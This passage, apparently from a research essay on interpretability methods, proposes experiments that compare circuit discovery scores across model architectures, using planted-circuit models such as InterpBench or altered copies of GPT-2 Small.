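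No published study appears to have trained models of several widths, depths and attention types to implement the same algorithm and then compared their circuit or intervention scores. InterpBench provides a training method for this, but it was designed to compare circuit discovery techniques.

Tests on planted models would probably underestimate the problem, because training these models so that nothing outside the circuit affects the output also removes the backup heads and overlapping mechanisms that complicate real models. Planting might also work less well in some architectures, so the researcher would have to confirm that each model contains the circuit.

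A version without training would take less compute. A researcher could add idle layers to GPT-2 Small or split its heads, as in the thought experiment on edge budgets, and run the usual search on the original and altered models. The model's redundancy and self-repair would stay the same, so any change in the score would come from the measurement. This would test the effects of depth and the number of heads, but not of differences that arise during training.
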